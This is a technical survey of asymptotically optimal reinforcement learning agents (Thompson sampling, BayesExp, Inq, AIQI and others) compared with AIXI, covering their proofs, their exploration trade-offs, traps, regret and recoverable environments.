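The 2011 paper in which Lattimore and Hutter proved their impossibility results also contains a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. The agent uses a list of all deterministic computable environments, in any order, and follows two rules.

1. Find the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history so far, and take the best action for it.
2. At step $t$, start a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$. The burst lasts about $\log t$ steps, and the agent chooses every action in it at random.

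AIXI averages over all the environments that fit the history, while this agent assumes that one of them is the true one. Lattimore and Hutter expect the two to behave quite similarly if the list puts simple environments first, except that AIXI may stop exploring. In the lever example, if the stingy environment comes first on the list, the agent pulls left until a burst makes it pull right. If that pull gives 1, the agent drops the stingy environment permanently.

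Under geometric discounting, the agent is weakly optimal with probability 1 in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The proof has three parts.

The agent eventually settles on one environment $\nu$ as its model, which need not be the true environment $\mu$. This is because it only moves down the list, and it never moves past $\mu$, since nothing contradicts $\mu$.

**The best plan for $\nu$ does well in $\mu$.** Suppose instead that its average loss did not go to zero. Then infinitely many bursts would start at steps where the plan loses at least some fixed amount. The effective horizon $h$ is constant under geometric discounting, so the later bursts all last longer than $h$. With two actions, the random choices in such a burst match the best policy for $\mu$ over the whole horizon with probability $2^{-(h+1)}$. This probability never shrinks, so a match eventually happens.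 The agent then sees something that $\nu$ did not predict, since otherwise the best plan for $\nu$ would already collect the extra reward. The agent therefore drops $\nu$, which contradicts the first part.

The share of time the agent spends in bursts tends to zero. With natural logarithms, it starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps, covering about 95 steps in total. In its first billion steps, it starts about 21 bursts, covering about 215 steps.

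Frequent tests would lose a lot of reward in Orseau's environment, where each visit to the right lever leads to a long stretch without reward. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, bursts of testing this rare would put the agent in such stretches for only about 1% of its first million steps and 0.002% of its first billion. Unlike AIXI, the agent finds out if the lever improves, because it can keep testing without losing much reward.

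The drawback is that the agent can learn extremely slowly. Suppose a lock opens only after a particular sequence of 30 presses on two buttons, and nothing indicates progress. Random pressing takes about a billion attempts to open it. The agent makes only about $(\ln t)^2/2$ random presses in its first $t$ steps, so if it relies on them, the number of steps it needs to open the lock will typically have about 20,000 digits.

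Lattimore and Hutter expect their theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of time, if the bursts grow with the horizon. They also note that fixing all the random choices in advance, using suitable random sequences, gives a deterministic policy. Like every deterministic policy, it cannot be strongly optimal.

An agent that explores by acting randomly doesn't use what it already knows about where it might learn something. In his 2013 thesis, Lattimore instead added a search for information to AIXI. His agent, *BayesExp*, usually acts exactly as AIXI would. But when the highest expected information gain of any policy over the next effective horizon exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the policy with that gain for the whole horizon, whatever the reward.

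*Information gain* measures how far an observation moves the posterior weights. One pull of the right lever reveals which of the two environments is true, so its expected gain is the full uncertainty in the prior:

$$0.05\ln\frac{1}{0.05} + 0.95\ln\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.2 .$$

Pulling the left lever reveals nothing, so the 0.2 remains available however long the agent waits. The threshold shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below 0.2, at which point the agent tries the right lever. AIXI never does, because it values information only for the reward it expects that information to bring.

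BayesExp also has to avoid exploring too much. The sum in the last formula is the *entropy* of the prior. If it is finite, it limits the total information the agent can expect to gain in its lifetime. Every exploration phase before step $t$ has an expected gain of at least $\varepsilon_t$, so the agent can expect at most $1/\varepsilon_t$ such phases per unit of entropy. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$, this gives the following limits.

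| Step | Threshold | Length of a phase | Largest expected share of time spent exploring, per unit of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.1 | 230 steps | 23% |
| $10^6$ | 0.03 | 344 steps | 1% |
| $10^8$ | 0.01 | 459 steps | 0.05% |

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class, including classes of random environments, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. The threshold can then fall slowly enough for the share in the last column to approach zero. This is impossible with the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, because a single phase at a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 99 times as long as the agent has been running.

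Leike and colleagues point out that BayesExp explores its environment class completely, so its predictions become accurate even for actions it does not take, whereas AIXI's predictions for those actions may remain inaccurate.

### Acting on a random draw from the posterior

*Thompson sampling*, a method for slot machines that dates from 1933, has no separate exploration phases. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments in 2016. Their agent repeats two steps:

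1. Draw an environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, at a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ that shrinks to zero over time.

In the lever example, each draw has a 5% chance of selecting the generous environment. If the tolerance is 0.01, each plan lasts 44 steps. When the generous environment is the true one, the agent finds the better lever after about 19 unsuccessful draws on average, or 836 steps. When the stingy environment is true, the agent eventually draws the generous one and pulls the right lever 44 times, although the first pull already rules that environment out, so the agent never draws it again.

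If the agent draws an environment that predicts rewards that are too high, it receives less than predicted and that environment loses weight. An environment that predicts rewards that are too low may keep its weight for a while, because following its best policy need not reveal any error. But the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it, or something equally good, and the higher rewards it then receives reduce the weight of the environments that predicted too little.

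This reasoning is enough for deterministic environments. In random ones, a disappointing reward may be bad luck, so Leike and colleagues used a different proof. It relies on a Bayesian agent's predictions becoming accurate for the policy it actually follows. Here that policy is a random mixture that includes the best policy for every environment that keeps some weight. If each of these environments has a weight of at least 0.1, the agent follows any given one of their policies through a whole horizon with probability at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$, squared because the horizon may extend past the next draw. If the probabilities of any event in the true environment $\mu$ and the drawn environment $\rho$ differ by at most 0.0001 under the agent's mixed policy, they therefore differ by at most 0.01 under each of the separate policies.

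Let $\delta$ be a small number that covers this disagreement and whatever lies beyond the horizon. With high probability at late steps,

$$V^{*}_{\mu} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\rho} + \delta \;\le\; V^{*}_{\rho} + \delta \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_{\mu} + 2\delta .$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each of the two policies has nearly the same value in both environments. The middle one holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is optimal in $\rho$. So $\pi^*_\rho$, the policy the agent follows, is nearly optimal in the true environment.

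The result is asymptotic optimality in mean for any countable class, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows. It therefore covers even the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, under which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of computable environments. An earlier proof by Ortega and Braun (2010) needed a finite class and strong assumptions about the posterior.

The bound holds with high probability at each late step, so rare bad draws can continue forever. Leike and colleagues give an example, again with geometric discounting. The agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step if it stays put. It can instead make a two-step detour to a place that may start giving a higher reward at some unknown step, or never. In the true environment, it never does. Environments in which the higher reward has started since the agent's last visit keep their weight until it visits again, so the agent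 keeps drawing one of them and making the detour.

After the first step of the detour, turning back has a value of $\gamma/2$, while going on has a value of at most $\gamma^2/2$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, these are 0.45 and 0.405. The agent always goes on, because it follows its plan for the drawn environment over a whole horizon. Its value at this point is therefore at least 0.045 below the best possible, and it reaches this point infinitely often with probability 1, which rules out strong optimality. The agent is still optimal in mean because it reaches this point less and less often.

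Leike and colleagues expect Thompson sampling to be strongly optimal if it draws a new environment at every step, under strong assumptions about the discount function. They leave open whether their own agent is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as weakly optimal and credit Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper with the proof. This is a mistake, because that paper proves optimality in mean, which does not imply weak optimality.

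### Exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

Inq, the agent with which Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that strong optimality is possible, avoids such commitments. It usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it may be distracted by an *expedition*, a plan for the next $m$ steps that maximises expected information gain. There is an expedition for every length $m$. At each step, Inq takes the next action of a given $m$-step expedition with probability

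$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, G\right\},$$

where $G$ is the information that the whole expedition was expected to bring when it began, and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term ensures that the probabilities for all expeditions, including those begun at earlier steps, add up to at most 1.

With $\eta = 1$, Inq pulls the right lever in the example with a probability of about 0.2 or more at each step. After the first pull, nothing remains to learn, so any new expedition has probability zero. Expeditions that began before the pull keep some probability until their $m$ steps are over, so exploration fades gradually.

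To complete an expedition, Inq has to choose it again at each of its $m$ steps. This prevents the sudden drops in value that occur under Thompson sampling in the detour, but it makes long expeditions extremely rare. At each step, Inq chooses a ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the probability that it chooses it ten times in a row is at most about $4\times10^{-31}$.

Exploration fades because Inq has only a finite amount to learn. From the definition of $\rho$,

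$$\rho^{\,m+1} \;\le\; \eta\,\rho^{\,m}\,G .$$

Here $\rho^m$ is the probability of choosing the expedition at all $m$ steps, so $\rho^m G$ is a lower bound on the information that Inq can expect to gain over the next $m$ steps. Added up over Inq's whole life, with allowance for overlapping expeditions, such gains cannot exceed a multiple of the entropy of the prior. Cohen and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t}\rho_t^{\,m+1}\right] \;\le\; \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w_\mu},$$

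where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy and $w_\mu$ the prior weight of the true environment. A sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms go to zero, so $\rho_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. For one-step expeditions in the generous environment, the bound is $0.2/0.05 = 4$. Inq can therefore expect at most 400 steps at which $\rho_t$ is 0.1 or more. (In fact it needs about five at most, because one pull settles the question.)

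The bound is vacuous if the entropy is infinite, as it is for the standard universal prior. Cohen and colleagues therefore use weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$, which fall slightly faster as complexity increases. They state that their results hold for any prior with positive weights, but this step of the proof also requires the prior to have finite entropy.

Since $\rho$ can go to zero only if $G$ does, even the most informative expedition of each length eventually yields almost no information. The squared error in Inq's prediction for any sequence of $m$ actions is at most $G$ divided by the posterior weight of the true environment, and that weight stays above some positive number. So Inq's predictions become accurate for every sequence of $m$ actions, and the Bayes-optimal action, which Inq by then almost always takes, becomes nearly optimal in the true environment.

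Inq is provably strongly optimal in any countable class of environments if its effective horizon is bounded. Its predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but an agent with a growing horizon needs accurate predictions further and further ahead, and Inq may not learn fast enough to make them. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

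They also compared an approximation of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simple grid worlds. In one cell of each grid, the agent received a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents planned six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures per decision, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, and the results were averages over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

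Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the short planning horizon. If Thompson sampling draws an environment whose reward lies more than six moves away, no plan can reach it, and the agent moves at random. From a corner, six moves reach 28% of the cells in the small grid but only 7% in the large one. Inq and BayesExp can always find something to learn at the edge of the area they have explored. The experiment suggests that information-seeking is practical when the class of models is small, but it is weak evidence about general environments, because exploring a grid well just means visiting new cells.

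### Assuming the best

Smaller classes allow a much simpler agent. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that assumes it is in the best environment it has not yet ruled out. For a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent picks the environment and policy that together have the highest value, and follows that policy until an observation or reward contradicts that environment. In the lever example, it pulls the right lever at once. If the reward is 0, it switches to the left lever for good.

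A finite class allows only finitely many contradictions, so the agent eventually makes its last change. From then on, it gets exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. These are worth at least as much as the rewards the best policy would get in the true environment, because the agent chose the most promising environment from a set that included the true one. The agent is therefore exactly optimal from that step on. Bayes-optimal agents can fail to become optimal even in a finite class, as the lever example shows.

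Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of bad steps. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum in at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal{M}|\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 460 steps per environment, or 460,000 steps for a class of 1,000.

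An optimistic agent can keep making the same mistake forever if the class is infinite. Suppose the class contains an environment in which the right lever always gives 0 and, for every $k$, one in which it gives 0 before step $k$ and 1 from then on. The left lever gives 1/2 in all of them. Each time the agent pulls the right lever and gets 0, some environment consistent with the history still gives 1 for pulling it at the next step. If the right lever in fact always gives 0, the agent pulls it forever and gets no reward.

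The history may never strictly contradict a stochastic environment, so the agent needs another way to discard hypotheses. The agent drops an environment once the probability that environment gives to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability given by any environment in the class. This rule can eliminate the true environment by chance, with probability at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. With 1,000 environments and $z = 0.00001$, the agent therefore has at least a 99% chance of eventually coming within any given distance of the optimum and staying there.

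Sunehag and Hutter extended this to *compact* classes, in which a finite number of environments can approximate all the others to any desired accuracy. One example is the class of all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. The agent can use such a finite sample if it accepts a small fixed loss. To make the loss vanish, it must also keep every environment within a certain distance of those that pass the test, and shrink this distance as the evidence grows. The proof assumes that such a distance exists and that the probabilities of the history satisfy a technical condition.

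### Learning values without a model

All of these agents use explicit models of their environment. Kim and Lee proved in 2026 that an agent does not need one. Their agent, AIQI, predicts for each action how much discounted reward will follow if it takes that action now and then follows its own policy. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

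AIQI learns these predictions from its past rewards, counted over $H$ steps and rounded down to one of $M$ levels. The result of an action is therefore unknown until $H$ steps later. To deal with this delay, AIQI uses $N$ predictors in rotation, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each predictor handles every $N$th step, so the result of its last prediction is known before it makes another.

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI is *strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal* under suitable settings, which means that with probability 1 its gap from the best possible value is at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit. AIXI lacks even this weaker property for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, since it stays 1/2 below the optimum in one of Orseau's environments. The theorem for AIQI requires demanding settings.

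| Setting | Requirement | For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of random actions | $\tau \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | At most one step in 10,000 |
| Levels of reward | $M \ge 10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | At least 10,000 |
| Steps counted | $H$ covers all but $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the discounted weight | At least 917 |
| Number of predictors | $N \ge H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | At least 1,307 |

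AIQI never stops taking random actions, so every sequence of actions of a given length keeps a positive probability. Predictions that become accurate for AIQI's own behaviour must therefore become accurate for these alternative sequences too. However, with two actions and the settings in the table, the lower bound on the probability of a particular sequence of 391 actions is only about $10^{-1682}$, and the proof needs prediction errors that are small even compared with that bound.

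Once the predictions are accurate, AIQI nearly always takes the best next action, given how it will behave later. This limits its total loss, which at each step is at most the loss from the current action plus $\gamma$ times the expected total loss from the next step. With the settings in the table, applying this inequality 391 times leaves at most 0.02 for everything further ahead. Random actions, rounding and the finite horizon add at most 0.06, and prediction errors at most 0.02, so the total loss is within the required 0.1.

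The theorem also assumes a *grain of truth*: AIQI's predictors must give positive weight to the true probabilities of its own future rewards. This is stronger than the usual requirement that the agent's class contain the true environment. The probabilities depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends in turn on the predictors. Kim and Lee can meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device. The discounting must also be geometric or faster.

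The same proof works for Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions instead of planning them. If Self-AIXI also takes occasional random actions, it is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal without the original result's assumption about how good its model of itself is. That model must still include its true policy.

Kim and Lee tested a simplified AIQI on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a small version of poker and a 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. Given the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward than a program that approximates AIXI, mainly because it does not spend time simulating possible futures. The AIXI program can play optimally with far more computation. These runs used only 9 or 13 levels of reward and set $N$ equal to $H$, so the theorem does not cover them.

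### What separates these agents from AIXI

Judged by AIXI's own prior, the extra exploration can never improve an agent's value at the start of its life, but this disadvantage can disappear later. Kim and Lee prove that if a policy is strongly $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment of a class, then its value in the mixture also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum in the limit, along its own history. Inq meets this condition for every $\varepsilon$, so its behaviour eventually becomes almost Bayes-optimal.

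The agents differ in the history each produces. The proof for Inq shows that if the Bayes-optimal policy for Inq's prior takes over after Inq has explored for long enough, that policy also becomes nearly optimal in the true environment. AIXI may never collect the evidence that Inq gathers by exploring.

The guarantees for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq hold for every prior that gives all environments in the class positive weight, if each theorem's other conditions are met, such as finite entropy for Inq. A dogmatic prior cannot permanently prevent these agents from being asymptotically optimal. If it gives 99% of its weight to an environment that punishes disobedience, Thompson sampling still draws a different environment about once in 100 draws. The bursts agent works with any order of the list, the optimistic agent has no prior, and AIQI needs positive weight on the right predictor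 of its own rewards.

A bad prior can still delay learning enormously. None of the theorems gives a rate of convergence in general environments, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes of environments this large. Sunehag and Hutter's limit on the number of bad steps applies only to finite classes of deterministic environments.

Cohen and colleagues note that no computable agent, even one that uses random numbers, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The last column of the table therefore also shows what is possible in smaller classes of environments.

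| Agent | Form of optimality | Class | Horizon condition | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None of the four forms | All computable environments | Fails for all the usual discount functions | Incomputable |
| Bursts agent | Weak | All deterministic computable environments | Constant (geometric discounting) | Incomputable, but can run with random numbers if a program can list the class |
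| BayesExp | Weak | Any countable class | Grows more slowly than time | Incomputable for all computable environments, but programs approximate it in small classes |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | None | Incomputable for all computable environments, but programs approximate it in small classes |
| Inq | Strong | Any countable class, with a finite-entropy prior | Bounded | Incomputable for all computable environments, computable for finite classes |
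| Optimistic agent | Exactly optimal from some step on | Finite, deterministic | Constant (geometric discounting) | A program can approximate the values it compares |
| Optimistic agent | Gap goes to zero, with a chosen probability below 1 | Finite or compact, random | Constant (geometric discounting) | As above for finite classes |
| AIQI | Strong, up to a fixed $\varepsilon$ | Environments for which its predictors have a grain of truth | Bounded (geometric or faster discounting) | Incomputable for all computable environments, but a simplified version runs |

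## Is asymptotic optimality worth having? Traps, regret and recovery

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, but some other agents are, and their guarantees do not depend on a favourable prior. In the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike therefore calls asymptotic optimality the only nontrivial and objective notion of optimality for general environments, but warns readers to take it "with a grain of salt".

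One problem with asymptotic optimality is that an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, where no other policy would do better. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could become weakly asymptotically optimal by seeking out traps on purpose, since the best policy inside a trap is easy to find. Lattimore and Hutter thought this problem was probably unavoidable for any learning algorithm in an environment where mistakes can be permanent, and noted that "probably approximately correct" guarantees for finite Markov decision processes share it.

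Asymptotic optimality also places no limit on what an agent does in any finite time. An agent can act randomly for a billion steps, then switch to a strongly optimal policy, and still be strongly optimal. This fits badly with discounting, which gives early steps the most weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first thousand steps carry more than 99.99% of the weight in the agent's initial value, but what the agent does in them has no effect on whether it is asymptotically optimal.

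The third problem is that the agent has to explore even when it expects the result to be terrible. Suppose the left lever always gives 1/2, and the right lever leads to heaven with probability 0.1 and to hell with probability 0.9. BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, regardless of the reward it expects. Pulling the right lever once has an expected gain of about 0.33 units of information. If the threshold is $t^{-1/4}$, BayesExp pulls that lever at about step 90, while still 90% sure that it leads to hell. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions it "itself knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

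Leike sums up the dilemma in a sentence suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

### Why curiosity kills the cat

Cohen and colleagues turned this dilemma into a theorem in 2020. Suppose an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and the true environment satisfies a condition called *No Heaven*. Then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent gets destroyed".

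An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. The No Heaven condition is that the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by at least some fixed margin, although single rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often.

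The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything.

1. Suppose the agent eventually stops taking some action in a situation that keeps recurring. Construct an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent takes that action once more, and then gives reward 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent cannot tell it from the true one. By the No Heaven condition, the agent's value stays clearly below 1, while a single action would bring it to 1. The gap does not vanish, so the agent is not strongly optimal.
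2. A plan of several steps needs more care, because a discounting agent may not want to take ten bad steps to reach a distant heaven. The proof therefore adds one step at a time. The agent takes the first step of the plan infinitely often, by the argument above. Each time it has done so, heaven could be one further step away, so it must also take the second step infinitely often, and so on.
3. The agent therefore carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often, if the danger stays accessible. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it survives a thousand attempts with probability at most 37% and ten thousand with probability at most 0.005%. In the limit, it does not survive.

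Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for weakly optimal agents when the dangers are accessible in a fixed share of all steps. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven condition. For Thompson sampling, this must follow from how the agent explores, because Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean, and neither theorem covers that kind of optimality.

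Under the theorem, the agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this *incapacitation*, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself, and losing that ability would mean losing many others. The word does not fit agents in environments without dangers, where the theorem is no cause for concern. A chess program, for example, cannot destroy itself by playing chess, but it is not incapacitated.

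Like asymptotic optimality, the theorem also gives no time bound. Inq so rarely completes a ten-step expedition that, if reaching a trap takes ten deliberate steps, Inq may stay unharmed for longer than any machine will last. The theorem is more worrying when a trap is close by.

Cohen and colleagues tested this case on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a reward of −30 forever. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee, a new agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor, earned more on average over 20 runs than any of them. It also earned more than its mentor, who knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. The experiment did not include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it does not show whether AIXI's caution would have been enough.

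People do not try everything either. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether they could fly by jumping from high enough. The child thought it unlikely and never tested it, but was bothered that this caution might mean missing out.

### Is Bayes optimality the better standard?

If asymptotic optimality requires an agent to try actions that could be disastrous, AIXI's refusal to keep exploring begins to look sensible. A reader of the blog post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* suggested adopting Bayes optimality instead, but Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. He agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that it strikes the right balance. He therefore recommended "parenting" such an agent by guiding it towards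 situations where learning and safety conflict less.

The reply is correct, as the lever example shows. A Bayes-optimal agent that puts a weight of 0.9 on hell never pulls the right lever. One that puts a weight of 0.9 on heaven pulls it at once and, if it is wrong, is in hell by step 2. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore be safe, but is not guaranteed to be. In an environment that meets the theorem's conditions, an asymptotically optimal agent cannot be safe. This is an advantage of the Bayesian standard, but only for someone who can supply a sensible prior.

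Another reader suggested that the theorem matters only because the agent takes absurd environments seriously. The reader argued that we know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so we need not explore as if they might. Cohen answered that we are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection has some force against the proof, which relies on a heaven that could appear after any action at any time. But an agent that excludes such environments in advance is no longer optimal in all computable environments, which the standard requires.

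A third reader asked for a weaker guarantee that is still useful but does not amount to maximising expected reward. Cohen had no good answer beyond Mentee. The same reader later observed that requiring a strategy to do well on a distribution of plausible environments means applying the Bayesian standard again.

### One safe arm and a hundred others

Leike and colleagues compare the two standards on a bandit without traps. There are $n$ possible environments, all equally likely, and $n+1$ arms. The first arm always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. One of the others always gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with a short enough horizon takes the safe arm forever and loses $\varepsilon$ per step. Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the posterior, tries $n/2$ arms on average before it finds the best one.

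This count assumes that the agent makes a new draw after every failure. Leike and colleagues prove their theorem for an agent that follows each draw for a whole effective horizon, so a bad draw causes a far larger loss. For $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected total losses compared with the best arm are as follows.

| Steps | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson sampling, new draw every step | Thompson sampling, new draw every 459 steps |
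|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 49.5 | 984 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 49.5 | about 8,900 |
| 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 49.5 | about 22,700 |

The Bayes-optimal agent looks better for the first 9,900 steps if Thompson sampling draws at every step, and for about 4.5 million steps if it draws every 459 steps. After that, Thompson sampling stays ahead.

Much of this difference comes from the discount function. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Bayes-optimal agent gives almost no weight to rewards at step 10,000. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, searching through all the arms is worth slightly more than the safe arm's 0.995, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores too.

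The Bayes-optimal agent's behavior also depends on its prior. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it tries a risky arm first if it gives that arm a weight above about two thirds and spreads the rest evenly. It finds the best arm at once if its confidence is justified, but with a misleading prior it may test the wrong arm and then settle for the safe one. Thompson sampling instead keeps searching and tries at most 99 wrong arms.

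If the comparison included traps, so that a wrong arm led to hell, Thompson sampling could never catch up, however long the lifetime. More generally, Genewein and colleagues note that exploring too much and exploring too little can both be suboptimal.

An agent can also meet one standard and come close to meeting the other. AIXI's class contains the Bayes mixture as one of its environments, so a designer can give the mixture 99% of the prior weight. Evidence never changes this weight, because the mixture predicts the same things as the whole prior. Thompson sampling then draws the mixture 99% of the time, and when it does, it acts as AIXI would. If each draw lasts for 99% of the discounted weight, the agent's initial value is within 0.02 of AIXI's, and the agent is still asymptotically optimal in mean.

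### Regret

A standard that penalises traps has to compare the agent with what was possible from the beginning. *Regret* does this. It is the expected total reward, without discounting, that a policy $\pi$ loses in its first $m$ steps compared with the best policy for the true environment $\mu$:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right].$$

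An agent stuck in a trap keeps earning less reward than a policy that avoided it, so its regret grows in proportion to $m$. Researchers usually call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has *sublinear* regret in all of them, meaning that $R_m/m$ goes to zero.

For small classes, regret also gives finite guarantees. In a bandit with $k$ arms, the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can guarantee over $m$ steps is of order $\sqrt{km}$. For ten arms and a million steps, this is about 3,200, or 0.3% of the steps. In a Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{SAdm}$. The *diameter* $d$ is the longest expected time the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, and a trap makes it infinite.

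In the HeavenHell pair, where the first action decides all later rewards, any fixed first action has regret $m$ in one of the two environments, and choosing by a coin toss gives expected regret $m/2$ in both. No policy therefore has sublinear regret in every computable environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that traps make sublinear regret impossible even for a finite class of environments. Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy, since every policy is asymptotically optimal in the HeavenHell pair.

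### Environments that allow recovery

Sublinear regret becomes possible if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment $\mu$ *recoverable* if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\right| \to 0 .$$

Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, and another follows the worst possible policy until step $t$ and then switches to the best one. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their values from step $t$ onwards goes to zero as $t$ grows.

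Leike and colleagues prove that a policy has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, the true environment is recoverable, and the discount function meets three conditions.

The proof combines two facts about late steps. Optimality in mean ensures that the agent does nearly as well as possible from its current position. Recoverability ensures that this position is nearly as good as the one the best policy would have reached. So from some step $t_0$ onwards, no rival's expected discounted reward exceeds the agent's by more than a small $\varepsilon$. The proof then writes the undiscounted total as a weighted sum of discounted totals, one for each starting step. For $\varepsilon \le 1/2$, the resulting bound simplifies to

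$$R_m \;\le\; t_0 + \varepsilon m + 3H_m(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_m(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon at step $m$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a million steps, the bound is $t_0$ plus about 11,400. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers the long-run loss per step as far as one likes, but nobody knows how large $t_0$ is. The theorem therefore does not give a finite guarantee either.

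Even so, it is a strong argument for asymptotic optimality, because the agent does not need to know that its environment is recoverable. Thompson sampling can start with a prior over all computable environments, including those with traps, and have sublinear regret whenever the true environment is recoverable. AIXI cannot do this, as one of Orseau's environments shows. There, AIXI gives up on a lever that later gives reward 1 at every pull, and takes 1/2 from the other lever forever. The environment is recoverable, since switching levers once repairs any earlier mistake. AIXI's regret there is about $m/2$, while Thompson sampling's is sublinear under geometric discounting.

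### What the discount function has to satisfy

Regret counts every step equally and value does not, so the theorem needs conditions that keep the two from drifting apart.

- *Every step has positive weight.* If all even steps had weight 0, an agent could throw away the reward at each of them and still have the best possible value. In a bandit whose best arm gives 1, its regret would be $m/2$.
- *The weights never increase.* Otherwise the agent could take its losses at the steps that count least. If the weight of even steps shrank towards zero compared with their neighbours, losing every even reward would cost almost no value in the long run, but the regret would again be $m/2$.
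- *The effective horizon grows more slowly than time.* Leike's reason is that the agent could otherwise keep spending a fixed share of its horizon on exploration, and so lose a fixed share of all the reward so far.

The third failure is easiest to see when the horizon grows much faster than time, as it does with weights $1/(k(\ln k)^2)$. The steps from $t$ to $2t$ then carry about 5% of the remaining weight at step one million and 2.4% at step $10^{12}$. An agent can waste infinitely many such blocks while its gap goes to zero, yet at the end of each wasted block it has lost at least half of all the reward available so far. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, where the horizon is proportional to time, a block carries half the remaining weight. Optimality in mean then allows wasted blocks only with a probability that shrinks to zero. The agent's actual losses may still repeatedly reach half of the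 reward available so far, even if its expected losses do not.

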